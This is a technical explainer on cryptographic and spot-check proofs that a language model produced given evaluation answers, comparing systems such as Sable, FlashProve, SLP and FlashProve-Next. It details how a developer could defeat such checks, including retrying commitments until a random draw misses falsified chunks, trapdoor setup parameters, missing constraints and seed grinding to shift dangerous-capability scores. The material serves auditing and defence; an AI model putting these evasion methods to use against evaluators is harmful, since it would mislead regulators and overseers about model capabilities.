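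Sable gives a detailed method for proving that a model chose its experts correctly, and Solberg applied it to a Qwen3 model that picks eight of 128 experts. For each token, the prover commits to a threshold score and marks each expert as chosen or not. The constraints require exactly eight experts to be marked as chosen, with their scores above the threshold and all others below it (a fixed rule settles ties). To use the chosen experts' weights in the proof, the prover stacks all the experts' matrices in one commitment and treats the expert's number as an extra index in the sum. The verifier then receives a claim about the whole stack and doesn't need to see the expert's number. Sable's proofs leak other information, but a system that also masks its messages could use this kind of argument to keep the routing secret.

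At 4 bits each, Maverick's weights take up about 200 gigabytes, more than a single GPU can hold. FlashProve therefore keeps them in the host computer's memory and streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments. Pogorelec reports that one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of host memory are enough. The prover waits until requests are complete and proves them together, 24 at a time in the main tests. Because the texts are already finished, it can process all their positions at once, and one transfer of a layer's weights can presumably serve the whole batch.

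FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, unlike Sable's. A common way to hide weights is to mix random numbers into the code. Suppose the secret weight is 7. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and encodes the weight as $7+5X$. Opening the code at $X=3$ reveals 22, which is equally consistent with every possible weight, because for each weight some random number would give 22. Opening it at a second point would reveal the 7. A real code contains far more random numbers, so it can be opened at many points, though still a limited number, without revealing the weights.

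FlashProve's commitment, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare, has a limit of this kind. Solberg puts it at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. That is enough for most evaluations, but a provider that also proved its everyday traffic could reach the limit. The provider would then have to publish a second commitment and convince outsiders that both fix the same weights. Song's design avoids the limit by opening the committed weights inside the proof, where the verifier cannot see them.

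### Sable and the danger of wrapping around the prime

Sable's prime is $p=2^{31}-2^{24}+1$, or 2,130,706,433. Numbers below it fit in a single machine word, which makes the prover fast. But the numbers inside a language model come close to this size. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about half a billion, and a softmax total over a million tokens can reach about a billion. If an equation's true value exceeds $p$, it wraps around to its remainder after division by $p$, and a false result can look correct.

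Rounding 45/8 with 101 as the prime shows how a wrong answer can pass. The check requires that $49-8c$, taken modulo 101, be one of the numbers 0 to 7, where $c$ is the claimed answer. The correct answer, 6, passes because it gives 1. But 44 also passes, because 8 × 44 = 352 leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101, so the result is 0. A second lookup that restricts $c$ to the numbers 0 to 11 rules out the wrong answer, because $8c$ then stays below 101.

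Solberg attaches such bounds to every constraint and proves that, within them, an equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary whole numbers. He also proves that each step has only one valid output. The bounds are easy to miss. Before he added one of them, a random search found false values that would have passed.

Lookup counts can also wrap around. In the LogUp identity, $p$ copies of a value $a$ outside the table add up to $p/(Z-a)$, which is zero in the field, so the check misses them. The proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times $p$. Sable splits them into groups of at most $2^{30}$, about half of $p$, and keeps separate counts for each group.

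All this assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the developer of a confidential one could commit to larger weights that make the constraints wrap, so it would also have to prove that all the weights are in range. Solberg has not built this additional proof, which would take about 33 billion lookups, once per model release.

The full trace would take up several terabytes, so the prover never holds more than one layer's part of it at a time. It first runs the model forward layer by layer, commits to each layer's numbers and keeps only those that the next layer takes as input. Once it has committed to every layer, it can draw the lookup challenges. It then works backward from the answer, recomputes each layer's numbers from that layer's stored input and runs the sumchecks.

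### What an accepted proof establishes

Systems built from the same parts prove different statements.

| System | Models | What an accepted proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | up to 13 billion parameters | The operations of a pass through an approximated version of the model are correct |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | The computation behind a single token is correct, in a partial implementation |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | The model generated every token of the answer |
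| FlashProve, default | Llama 4 Maverick | The committed integer model ranks this token first after this text of at most 1,024 tokens |
| FlashProve, optional setting | Llama 4 Maverick | Every token of a stored reply passes a looser test than ranking first |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models | The committed integer model produces exactly this answer from this question, seed and settings, and stops where its rule requires |

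FlashProve's default statement suits a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. In Solberg's sample, MMLU questions with five solved examples averaged about 700 tokens, so most would probably fit, although Llama divides text into tokens somewhat differently. GSM8K mathematics problems with eight solved examples averaged 1,330 tokens before the model wrote anything.

Under the default setting, the developer would need a separate proof for every token of a written answer, each with the text so far as its input. A 300-token answer would take 300 proofs, and 20,000 such answers would take six million, more than a third of the proofs one commitment allows. The optional setting covers a whole reply in one proof, but its test is looser, so more than one reply to the same question could pass. FlashProve does not check sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

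Sable's statement contains the commitment $C$, the question $x$, the answer $y$, the decoding settings and a random number from the client. The settings are the temperature (which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens), the maximum length and the stop tokens. The seed is a hash of the client's number, the commitment, the question and the settings. A valid proof shows that $C$ fixes some weights $W$, that $y$ is the integer model's output from $W$, $x$ and the seed, and that $y$ ends at its first stop token or at the maximum length. The statement also includes a fingerprint of everything else that defines the model, such as the lookup tables and scales. The verifier must get this fingerprint from someone other than the provider, because the provider could otherwise change the model by choosing different tables. The verifier also needs the complete input, so a provider with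 a secret system prompt could not use Sable without revealing the prompt.

FlashProve's default proof covers two parts of the full statement for a proved evaluation, the commitment and one step of $\mathsf{Gen}$ that always picks the most probable token. Neither this proof nor Sable's covers the grades or the average.

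## Proofs that check only a random part of the computation

Sable and FlashProve prove every step of a trace, which takes far more computing than running the model. A spot-check proof commits to the whole trace but checks only a random part of it. This takes less computing but misses any false step outside that part.

A full proof also uses random checks, but each check depends on the whole trace. Sumcheck combines all the numbers in a matrix, and the Reed–Solomon code spreads each number over more than half of the encoded positions, so a single error shows up almost anywhere the verifier looks. In a spot-check proof, an error affects only its own part of the trace, so the verifier finds it only by sampling that part.

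An auditor can also sample whole questions, for example by demanding full proofs for 100 of 2,000 answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) samples whole requests to audit a provider's ordinary traffic. Auditing a single request exposes a substituted model more than 40% of the time, but it can expose a model with compressed weights as little as 1.3% of the time. That rate is still enough to catch a provider that compresses the model for everyone, since 3,000 audited requests would raise about 39 alarms and only three are allowed.

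### Commit, draw, open

Every spot-check proof follows the same order:

1. The prover runs the model and commits to the trace and the answer.
2. A random draw selects parts of the trace.
3. The prover opens or proves those parts, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.

The prover must fix the trace before a random draw selects which parts to check. If it knew the draw in advance, it could compute only the selected parts honestly, and if it could still change the trace after the draw, it could repair those parts. Election auditors use the same order for the same reason. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that they fix the list of ballots before a public draw selects the ones to inspect.

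Some systems follow this order without a cryptographic proof of the computation. In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), verifiers rerun the model on the finished text and compare sampled internal values. This takes about 1% as much computation as generating the text, but every verifier needs the weights, so the scheme doesn't suit a confidential model.

### Sampled Layerwise Proofs

SLP, the system that Lim and Yong published in September 2026, cuts the trace into chunks, roughly two per layer. The prover commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share the commitment at their boundary, so the output of one must be the input of the next. The prover then proves a few randomly drawn chunks, and always proves the first and last, which link the trace to the question and the answer.

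Suppose that $M$ chunks are open to the draw, $b$ of them are false, and the draw selects $s$. The probability of missing every false chunk is the number of ways to draw only good chunks, divided by the number of ways to draw any:

$$q=\binom{M-b}{s}\bigg/\binom{M}{s}.$$

In the largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the trace had 163 chunks. The prover proved the first and last chunks and three drawn at random from the other 161. A single false chunk among those 161 would have a 3/161 chance of being caught, or 1.9%. Drawing 20 chunks instead of three would raise this to 12.4%. The text was at most eight tokens long. Committing and proving took 21 minutes and checking took 46 seconds, but running the integer model on a CPU beforehand took 13.5 hours.

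One false chunk can be enough to change an answer. Suppose the committed model would answer "Sydney" and the developer wants "Canberra". The developer replaces the numbers entering the last chunk with numbers that give "Canberra" the highest score, then computes the last chunk correctly from them. The mandatory check at the output passes, and the only false chunk is the second-to-last one.

Lim and Yong also proved one TinyLlama trace at five levels of checking. They timed the proof once at each level, and some chunks take longer to prove than others.

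| Chunks drawn, out of 45 | Time to commit and prove | Share of the full time | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 13% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 22% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 26% | 22.2% |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% | 100% |

The prototype is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs may reveal something about the weights.

### Retrying until the draw misses

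A full proof can safely take its challenges from a hash, as a SNARK does, because each dishonest attempt has a negligible chance of success. In a spot-check proof, a dishonest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, which may be large. If the challenges would expose the cheating, the prover can alter a commitment slightly to get a new hash and therefore new challenges. On average, it needs $1/q$ attempts to succeed.

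Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2. They falsified one boundary, which made two of 25 chunks false, and committed to new versions of it until the draw missed both. An attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, because it didn't require running the model again. With ten chunks drawn, an honest draw would have caught the falsification 65% of the time, yet the attack needed only three attempts on average. The longest of 200 trials took 16 attempts, or a fifth of a second. With the Llama-2-70B settings, the first attempt would nearly always succeed. (A developer can search for a convenient answer seed in a similar way, but here it searches for a convenient check.)

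The remedy is for the auditor to supply the randomness. The auditor opens a session for a particular model, question and answer, and a recording service accepts exactly one set of commitments for it. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which determines the draw, only after the commitments are recorded. A developer that could register several sets of commitments, or start a new session after an unlucky draw, could keep trying until it got a favorable one. The developer can still refuse to deliver a proof after seeing the draw, so an evaluation has to count a missing proof as a failed one.

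The random number can also come from a public beacon, a service that publishes random values at set times. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes a design from the US standards agency NIST in which a party publishes a statement $S$ and later hashes it with the beacon's value $R$ to get the seed. Everyone must agree in advance which value to use. Whoever produces the value may be able to cheat. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes attackers who learn a value early, or compute several and release only a favourable one. An auditor can avoid relying on a beacon by sending a number directly, but then needs signed evidence of the exchange to convince anyone else that the commitments came before the number.

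### Enough checks to survive retries

FlashProve-Next can also work without an outside challenge, by making so many checks that retrying becomes hopeless. If at least a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, a random check misses it with a probability of at most $1-\sigma$. To keep the total risk below $\varepsilon$ over $Q$ attempts, the prover needs

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)}\right\rceil$$

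checks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and reserves a risk of $2^{-41}$ for this kind of miss. At the default threshold of one half, this gives 105 checks.

The system makes 105 checks in each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text, and the choice of tokens. If all computation were in a single pool, a provider could use a less compute-intensive model to write the whole answer to a long prompt without reaching the threshold. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer takes only about 5% of the computation. When the challenge comes from outside, Song assumes fewer attempts and accepts a higher risk, so 51 checks per pool are enough.

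Even with only these 153 checks, producing the proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 570 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as generating the reply. To spend less on proving than on running the model, a service using Song's method would have to prove at most about 1% of its responses.

The thresholds work well against a substitute that needs less computation. When Song replaced Qwen3-0.6B with another small model, operations making up 82% of the computational work failed their checks. Compressing the weights to 4 bits made 68% fail. Skipped layers were harder to catch, because a provider could skip every second layer, save 38% of the work and record zeros as the inputs of the skipped operations. Since any weight times zero is zero, almost all of these operations passed. Song fixed this by also counting an operation as bad if any step leading up to it fails.

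But the default thresholds still let nearly half of the computation or of the tokens be wrong, while an evaluation result can depend on a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice answer. If a developer changes one token in a 500-token answer, 105 random token checks detect the change 19% of the time. Without an outside challenge, the developer would need only 1.2 attempts on average to avoid detection. With an outside challenge, the developer gets only one attempt, but the 51 token checks used in that case detect the change only 9.7% of the time. The developer could also falsify the internal numbers that lead to the token. The token checks would then pass, and the computation checks would have no better chance of finding the one false position.

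### A random path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs much less computation. The prover commits to the weights and to every activation. The verifier picks one number in the model's output at random, and the prover reveals the weights and activations that produced it. The verifier recalculates the number, then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, repeating this until it reaches the input.

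Checking single activations at random worked badly because two related models may differ noticeably only in their later layers, which a path from the output always passes through. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof on the same machine. The path proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it reveals the weights it uses. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead, but have not built this.

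They distinguish two kinds of soundness. Other-model soundness means that the test catches a prover that ran a different model and committed to that model's real trace. Their experiments support this. Even the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the base model it came from differed measurably on the sampled paths. Full soundness means that the test also catches a prover that invents an arbitrary trace. Attempts to construct a false trace by numerical optimization failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths, but this rules out only the methods they tried.

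They leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. If a prover falsifies one number in a layer of $N$ numbers, a random path finds it with probability $1/N$. In an evaluation, the developer could falsify the final score of a single candidate token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path would start at the false score with probability 1/32,000.

### How many altered answers a spot check catches

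Suppose the developer commits to all its answers before an outside challenge, and each answer gets its own draw. If the check catches an altered answer with probability $p$, it catches at least one of $m$ altered answers with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^m.$$

Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of the 200 dangerous tasks in a test. To report 20% instead, the developer has to alter 80 answers. If the true score is just above a regulatory limit, altering one answer may be enough to bring it below the limit. The table also covers the case where an auditor picks ten of the 200 answers at random and demands full proofs for them.

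| Check | 1 altered answer | 10 altered | 80 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLP, Llama-2-70B settings | 1.9% | 17% | 78% |
| FlashProve-Next, 153 checks, one token in 500 altered | at most 9.7% | at most 64% | at most 99.97% |
| One random path, one false token score | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| Full proofs of ten random answers | 5% | 41% | 99.5% |

SLP can also prove several answers together. Twelve TinyLlama requests took 182 seconds in one proof, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds in separate proofs. But the twelve answers share one random draw, so if the developer falsifies the same chunk in all of them, the draw has one chance to find it instead of twelve. With the Llama-2-70B settings, seven such proofs covering 80 altered answers would detect the alterations only 12% of the time.

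For evaluations, sampling whole answers is often better than sampling parts of each answer. In the TinyLlama measurements, checking five chunks took 22% of the time of a full proof and caught a single false chunk 11% of the time. Fully proving a random 11% of the answers would catch an altered answer just as often, with about half the work. Sampling parts of each answer is better when a substitute model makes nearly every chunk false, because checking even one random chunk per answer would then almost certainly expose the substitution.

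A spot check can be enough when the reported score is far enough from the limit. For a 95% chance of detection, the SLP settings require 160 altered answers and FlashProve-Next requires at least 30, which are 8 and 1.5 percentage points on a test of 2,000 questions. Fully proving 100 random answers gives the same chance of detection when 58 answers, or 2.9 points, are altered. If the reported score is 10% and the limit is 20%, any of these methods is enough, provided that one failed check invalidates the whole evaluation.

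With a narrower margin, the check has to rely on deterrence. Lim and Yong calculate that if cheating is detected with probability 3/161, the penalty must be more than 54 times the cheater's gain. A provider that saves a few cents on a request could face such a penalty, but it is hard to imagine one large enough for a developer whose product launch depends on the score. If one successful answer can change the decision, the developer has to prove every answer in full.

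## How the proof system itself can fail

Even if a developer proves every answer in full, the proof system can fail in two ways. It can accept a false statement, meaning that someone with feasible computing power has a real chance of finding a proof that passes the verifier even though the weights behind $C$ did not earn the score. It can also leak, meaning that people who read the proofs learn more about the weights than the statement reveals. Cryptographers define the absence of leaks using a simulator, a program that receives only the public statement and writes imitation proofs. If nobody can tell the imitations from real proofs, the real ones reveal nothing more about the weights than the statement does, because the simulator never had the weights.

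### Missing constraints

The verifier checks only the constraints that the programmers wrote. If they forget one, a number in the trace can take values that no honest run would produce. Take the step that compares an answer with a key. Let $d$ be the difference between the two, both written as numbers. The grade $g$ should be 1 if $d=0$ and 0 otherwise. Two constraints achieve this with the help of an extra number $u$, which the prover supplies:

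$$g=1-d\,u,\qquad d\,g=0.$$

If the answer is right, the first constraint forces $g=1$. If it is wrong, the second forces $g=0$, and the prover satisfies the first by setting $u=1/d$. Without the second constraint, a developer could set $u=0$ and get full marks for any wrong answer. Without the first, it could grade a right answer 0, which would make a model look safer on a test of dangerous knowledge. An honest prover passes even if either constraint is missing, so testing only with honest runs would never reveal the omission.

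Implementation mistakes are common. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, collects 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK implementations. Nearly all of those in circuits came from missing constraints.

SLP's normalization step has a looser rule of this kind. Lim and Yong explain that the constraints accept any result within an error range, and that they have not proved that every result in the range leads to the same tokens. Llama-2-70B normalizes its numbers twice in each of 80 layers, so a dishonest developer would have many chances to change which token wins a near-tie. Checking every chunk would not catch this, because each chunk would satisfy the constraints. Solberg proved that each step in Sable has only one valid output, which removes this freedom, but no computer has checked the proof.

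### Setup parameters with a trapdoor

SLP's polynomial commitments need public parameters that someone computes from a secret number $\tau$. The parameters let people calculate with $\tau$ in disguised form without learning it. The commitment to a polynomial $f$ is the disguised value $f(\tau)$. To show that $f(z)=v$, the prover sends a disguised number $q$, and the verifier checks that

$$f(\tau)-v=q\,(\tau-z).$$

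An honest prover gets $q$ by dividing the polynomial $f(X)-v$ by $X-z$. If $v$ is false, the division leaves a remainder, and a prover who doesn't know $\tau$ cannot find a suitable $q$, but one who does can solve the equation for $q$. Suppose $\tau=4$, the prime is 101 and the committed value $f(\tau)$ is 7. To claim that $f(2)=50$, the prover needs $2q=7-50$, which is 58 modulo 101, so $q=29$ passes. The same calculation works for nearly any false value. A developer with this trapdoor could therefore prove any score for any committed model.

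Lim and Yong measured SLP with test parameters that the program generated locally. They warn that whoever generates such parameters may know the trapdoor. In an evaluation, that person could be the developer. A real deployment would need parameters from a public ceremony, in which many people each contribute a secret and at least one of them destroys theirs. Sable and FlashProve build their commitments from hashes and need no such secret.

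### Circuits that predict their own challenges

The Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, fails if the hash leaves out something the prover can still change. For example, a program that did not hash the lookup counts would let the prover choose them after learning the challenge, and so get a proof accepted that uses values not in the table. In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (2023), Dao, Miller and colleagues found 36 open-source implementations, across 12 proof systems, that left public information out of the hash.

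Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that a standard protocol based on GKR can fail even when the program hashes everything it should. Their attack uses a circuit that computes the hash itself. Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and the developer falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier compares the claim with the real outputs by blending each pair at a random point $r$, which comes from the hash. The malicious circuit works as follows:

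1. It recomputes the commitment to its own input and hashes it to obtain $r$.
2. It outputs $r$ and $r-1$, which cannot both be 0.
3. The verifier's blend is $(1-r)\,r+r\,(r-1)=0$, the same as for two zeros, so the check passes.

With $r=4$, for example, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the blend is −12 + 12 = 0. The prover can do the rest of the proof honestly. The three cryptographers also showed how to turn any circuit into one that computes the same function but permits a proof of a false output, so testing what a circuit does would not reveal the vulnerability.

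The usual security calculations don't cover this attack because they model the hash as a random function that no circuit can compute. Solberg calculates Sable's error of $2^{-103}$ under this idealization, called the random-oracle model. A plain transformer circuit contains no hash function, so the attack doesn't carry over directly to a language model, but a grading program written by the developer could contain a hash. Solberg also plans to shrink Sable's proofs by proving the verifier's computation, and has already built a circuit for BLAKE3, the hash that supplies Sable's challenges. An auditor would need to read such circuits or get them from someone other than the developer.

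The auditor can also supply a fresh random number after the commitments, as for a spot check, and require every later challenge to depend on it. The circuit's inputs are already fixed by then, so the circuit cannot compute the challenges. For proofs without a live auditor, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposes combining the hash with a new type of proof of work designed to defeat this family of attacks. The paper proves this combination secure in a modified idealized model.

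### What FlashProve's Lean proofs establish

Of these systems, FlashProve has the most thorough protection against mathematical mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic's model Claude helped build it. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step. The theorems cover soundness, zero knowledge and completeness (the verifier accepts an honest prover's proofs).

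A theorem about a protocol does not automatically apply to a program that implements it. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve therefore has two verifiers. One is a fast C++ program for daily use. The other is a slow program written in Lean, with a Lean proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof, though the C++ program could still contain a bug that no test triggered. If a product launch depends on a score, an auditor can run both.

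FlashProve's prover has not been formally checked. This matters little for soundness, because a correct verifier rejects a faulty prover's false proofs. But secrecy depends on the prover's random numbers. If a programming error made the numbers that mask the weights guessable, anyone who guessed them could recover the weights from the openings. The proofs would remain valid, so the verifier would not detect the error.

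Anthropic's team also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to check this by hand by reading the Lean statements, and the team supplies an interactive visualizer to help. If the Lean definition of the model left out a step, the soundness theorem could still be true, but it would apply to a different model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to write, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.

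AI-written proofs make this reading more important. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a paper into Lean can change the meaning of a statement until Lean accepts it. They found, for example, that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written argument. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

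A reader also has to look for axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because a false axiom can make every statement provable. The Ethereum Foundation counted four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for SP1, a system that proves runs of ordinary programs. Song reports 696 Lean declarations for FlashProve-Next, with only Lean's standard axioms and no unfinished proofs. These declarations cover soundness and parts of the verifier, but the simulator for the system's newest prover is still missing, so zero knowledge remains unproved for that prover.

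Lean's kernel can have bugs too. In August 2026, Lean's creator published two reports on soundness bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) has since announced a command that rechecks a proof with several independent kernels. Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof of its consistency, under close human supervision. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's copy of Lean can run this command on the published proofs.

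Closing the gap between protocol and code is possible but takes a great deal of proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's encryption library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and the processor's behavior. FlashProve's C++ verifier runs on an ordinary processor, so it seems a good candidate for similar work. Proving properties of the GPU prover, on which secrecy depends, would also require a formal description of the GPU.

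### What the proofs reveal about the model

Some systems reveal a model's dimensions, which developers of confidential models often keep secret. In SLP, a model with $L$ layers produces $2L+3$ chunks, so anyone who sees 163 chunks knows the model has 80 layers. FlashProve-Next is meant to hide depth, width and the use of experts by publishing only upper limits on sizes. Its settings for models without experts still reveal the approximate dimensions, and Song has put off hiding the type of architecture.

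Leaking weights is far more serious. Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 Sable proofs would expose a closed model comes from the positions that the verifier opens in the encoded weights. A count for a block of $N=2^{22}$ weights, about 4.2 million, gives the same figure. The code has $2N$ positions, which the prover opens in $N$ possible pairs. Any $N$ positions determine the weights, so an attacker needs to see half of the pairs. Random openings sometimes repeat, so this takes about

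$$N\ln 2\approx 2.9\text{ million}$$

openings. At 153 per proof, that is 19,000 proofs. Dividing the proofs among several auditors would not protect the developer, because the auditors could pool them.

FlashProve's masking prevents this as long as the developer respects the limit on batches per commitment. The limit protects the developer's secret and doesn't affect whether the scores are correct. For hash-based systems similar to Sable, the company Succinct has developed VEIL, a compiler that adds zero knowledge for about 3% more proving work. VEIL's security depends on thirty pages of new arguments. Nobody had peer-reviewed them when Dalal wrote *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, which describes using Claude to formalize the main theorems. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review.

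### A missing proof can leak too

A provider might serve a floating-point model but prove an integer version of it. When the two versions produce different tokens, even an honest provider cannot prove the answer it gave. The client can then infer something about the hidden computation from the missing proof, usually that two tokens had nearly equal scores.

Song argues that any such failure rate above zero breaks strict zero knowledge. Imagine an attacker who wants to know which of two sets of weights a provider uses. With the first set, a certain question never causes a failure. With the second, it causes one with probability $\delta$ each time. After $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure with the second set is

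$$1-(1-\delta)^n.$$

If the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1%, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a lower rate, the attacker just needs more attempts. No simulator can imitate this behavior for both models, because the failures depend on the weights, which the simulator doesn't have. Failures that depend only on public facts, such as an announced outage, don't cause this problem.

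Each missing proof reveals very little, so recovering billions of weights this way looks impractical. An attacker could more plausibly test a guess about a smaller secret, such as the hidden system prompt. An evaluation that counts missing proofs as failures would show exactly which questions caused them. A developer can avoid failures from mismatched versions by running the integer model for the evaluation. FlashProve-Next instead accepts honest rounding errors and aims for at most one failure in $2^{20}$ responses, even on prompts designed to cause one. At that rate, an evaluation with 20,000 answers would have about a 2% chance of any missing proof. Song also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets, because a client could use them to learn about those secrets.

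### What published answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides only information that is not in the statement it proves. If the statement includes the model's answers, a competitor can train another model to imitate them, however well the proof hides the weights. Constantin notes that AI labs have accused rivals of such distillation campaigns this year. The answers from one evaluation add little to what a competitor could collect through a public interface, but if the developer keeps the model internal, those answers may be the only samples that outsiders can get, and the proof guarantees that they are genuine.

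Publishing a model's answers to dangerous questions can also do harm directly, because a model that passes a test of weapons knowledge may have written usable instructions. The developer can keep the answers hidden inside the proof and publish only the grades, but outsiders then cannot read the answers to judge whether the grading was fair. Publishing only the average score would also hide the grades for individual questions, which could show a malicious user which tasks the model can help with.

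## Sampled answers and who chooses the random seed

A score can be misleading if the developer chose the random seeds, even if the proof is sound and hides the weights. When a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right and wrong answers are all genuine outputs of the committed weights, so whoever chooses the seed can choose which kind of answer goes into the score.

### How a seed fixes an answer

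The last layer of a language model gives each candidate token $j$ a score $z_j$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so the most probable token becomes more likely and the others less likely. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

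The random number for each draw, $u_t$, comes from hashing the seed together with the position $t$ in the answer. The software picks the token $y_t$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{j<y_t}p_j\;\le\;u_t\;<\;\sum_{j\le y_t}p_j .$$

At a temperature of 1, the three tokens cover the intervals from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1, so $u_t=0.62$ gives the second token. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's interval extends to 0.658, so the same $u_t$ gives the first token.

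Sable carries out this rule in whole numbers. Solberg gives the most probable token a weight of 4,096 and the others proportionally less, here 2,458 and 1,638. The weights add up to 8,192, and multiplying this total by 0.62 and rounding down gives 5,079, which falls in the second token's range of 4,096 to 6,553. Because every step is exact, only one token can pass the check.

### Which sampling rules the systems prove

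Sable proves sampling more completely than the other systems, since its proof covers every draw from the seed. Solberg's tests include forged proofs in which the tokens do not follow from the seed, and the verifier rejects them.

FlashProve's default proof and SLP's proof cover only greedy decoding. Under FlashProve's looser optional setting, a developer could choose among all the replies that pass. If two tokens pass at each of 20 positions, the developer has about a million replies to choose from.

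To prove random sampling, FlashProve-Next derives the random numbers from a secret key and two nonces (numbers meant for one use), one from the client and one from the server. The developer commits to the key along with the model. Without the server's nonce, a client could send the same nonce repeatedly and learn about the model's token scores from the answers. But the developer can try many server nonces and keep the one that gives the answer it prefers. Song lists this among the manipulations that the system does not try to prevent.

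The sampling rule in FlashProve-Next also has to tolerate rounding errors. With plain cumulative stretches, a small error in one token's probability would move the boundaries of all the tokens after it, and even a very improbable token could pass when $u_t$ fell close to its stretch. Song instead divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens. The software adds Gumbel noise, a random number drawn from a particular distribution, to the logarithm of each group's total probability and picks the group with the largest result. This selects each group with exactly its share of the probability. The software then applies the cumulative rule within that group to choose the token.

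Some leeway remains, and the developer can tell when more than one token would pass because it knows the key. For a token with a probability of 10% in a group with a total of 20%, Song estimates that the developer could get the token accepted at most about 10.1% of the time, at a temperature of 1 and with 32-bit scores. With 16-bit scores the figure could be nearly 20%, so the system requires 32 bits. This leeway is in addition to the default threshold for tokens that break the rule.

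The sampling rule in a proved evaluation can also differ from the one users get. Qwen3's default settings limit sampling to the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the first version of FlashProve-Next does not support such a limit. In an evaluation proved with that version, Qwen3's answers would be somewhat more varied than under the settings its developer recommends.

### How far grinding can move a score

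Seed grinding means trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives the preferred result. On a question that a model solves with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ seeds gives a correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p=0.3$, the chance that at least one of ten seeds gives a correct answer is 97%. A developer that can pick a separate seed for each question could report a score of about 97% when the true score is 30%. The model would have produced every answer, so proving each one in full would not reveal the problem.

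The developer has less freedom if one seed governs the whole test, because a seed that helps on one question may hurt on another. The gain then depends on how much the score varies from seed to seed. For $n$ questions solved with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

If the model solves each of 100 questions half the time, the standard deviation of its score, $\sigma$, is 5 percentage points. The best of 1,000 seeds scores about 66% on average, which is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean of 50%.

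| Seeds tried for the whole test | Average best score, 100 questions | Average best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 51.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 52.8% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 53.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 55.4% |

These figures are close to the worst case for a true score of 50%. If the model always solved half of the questions and never solved the other half, every seed would give exactly 50%.

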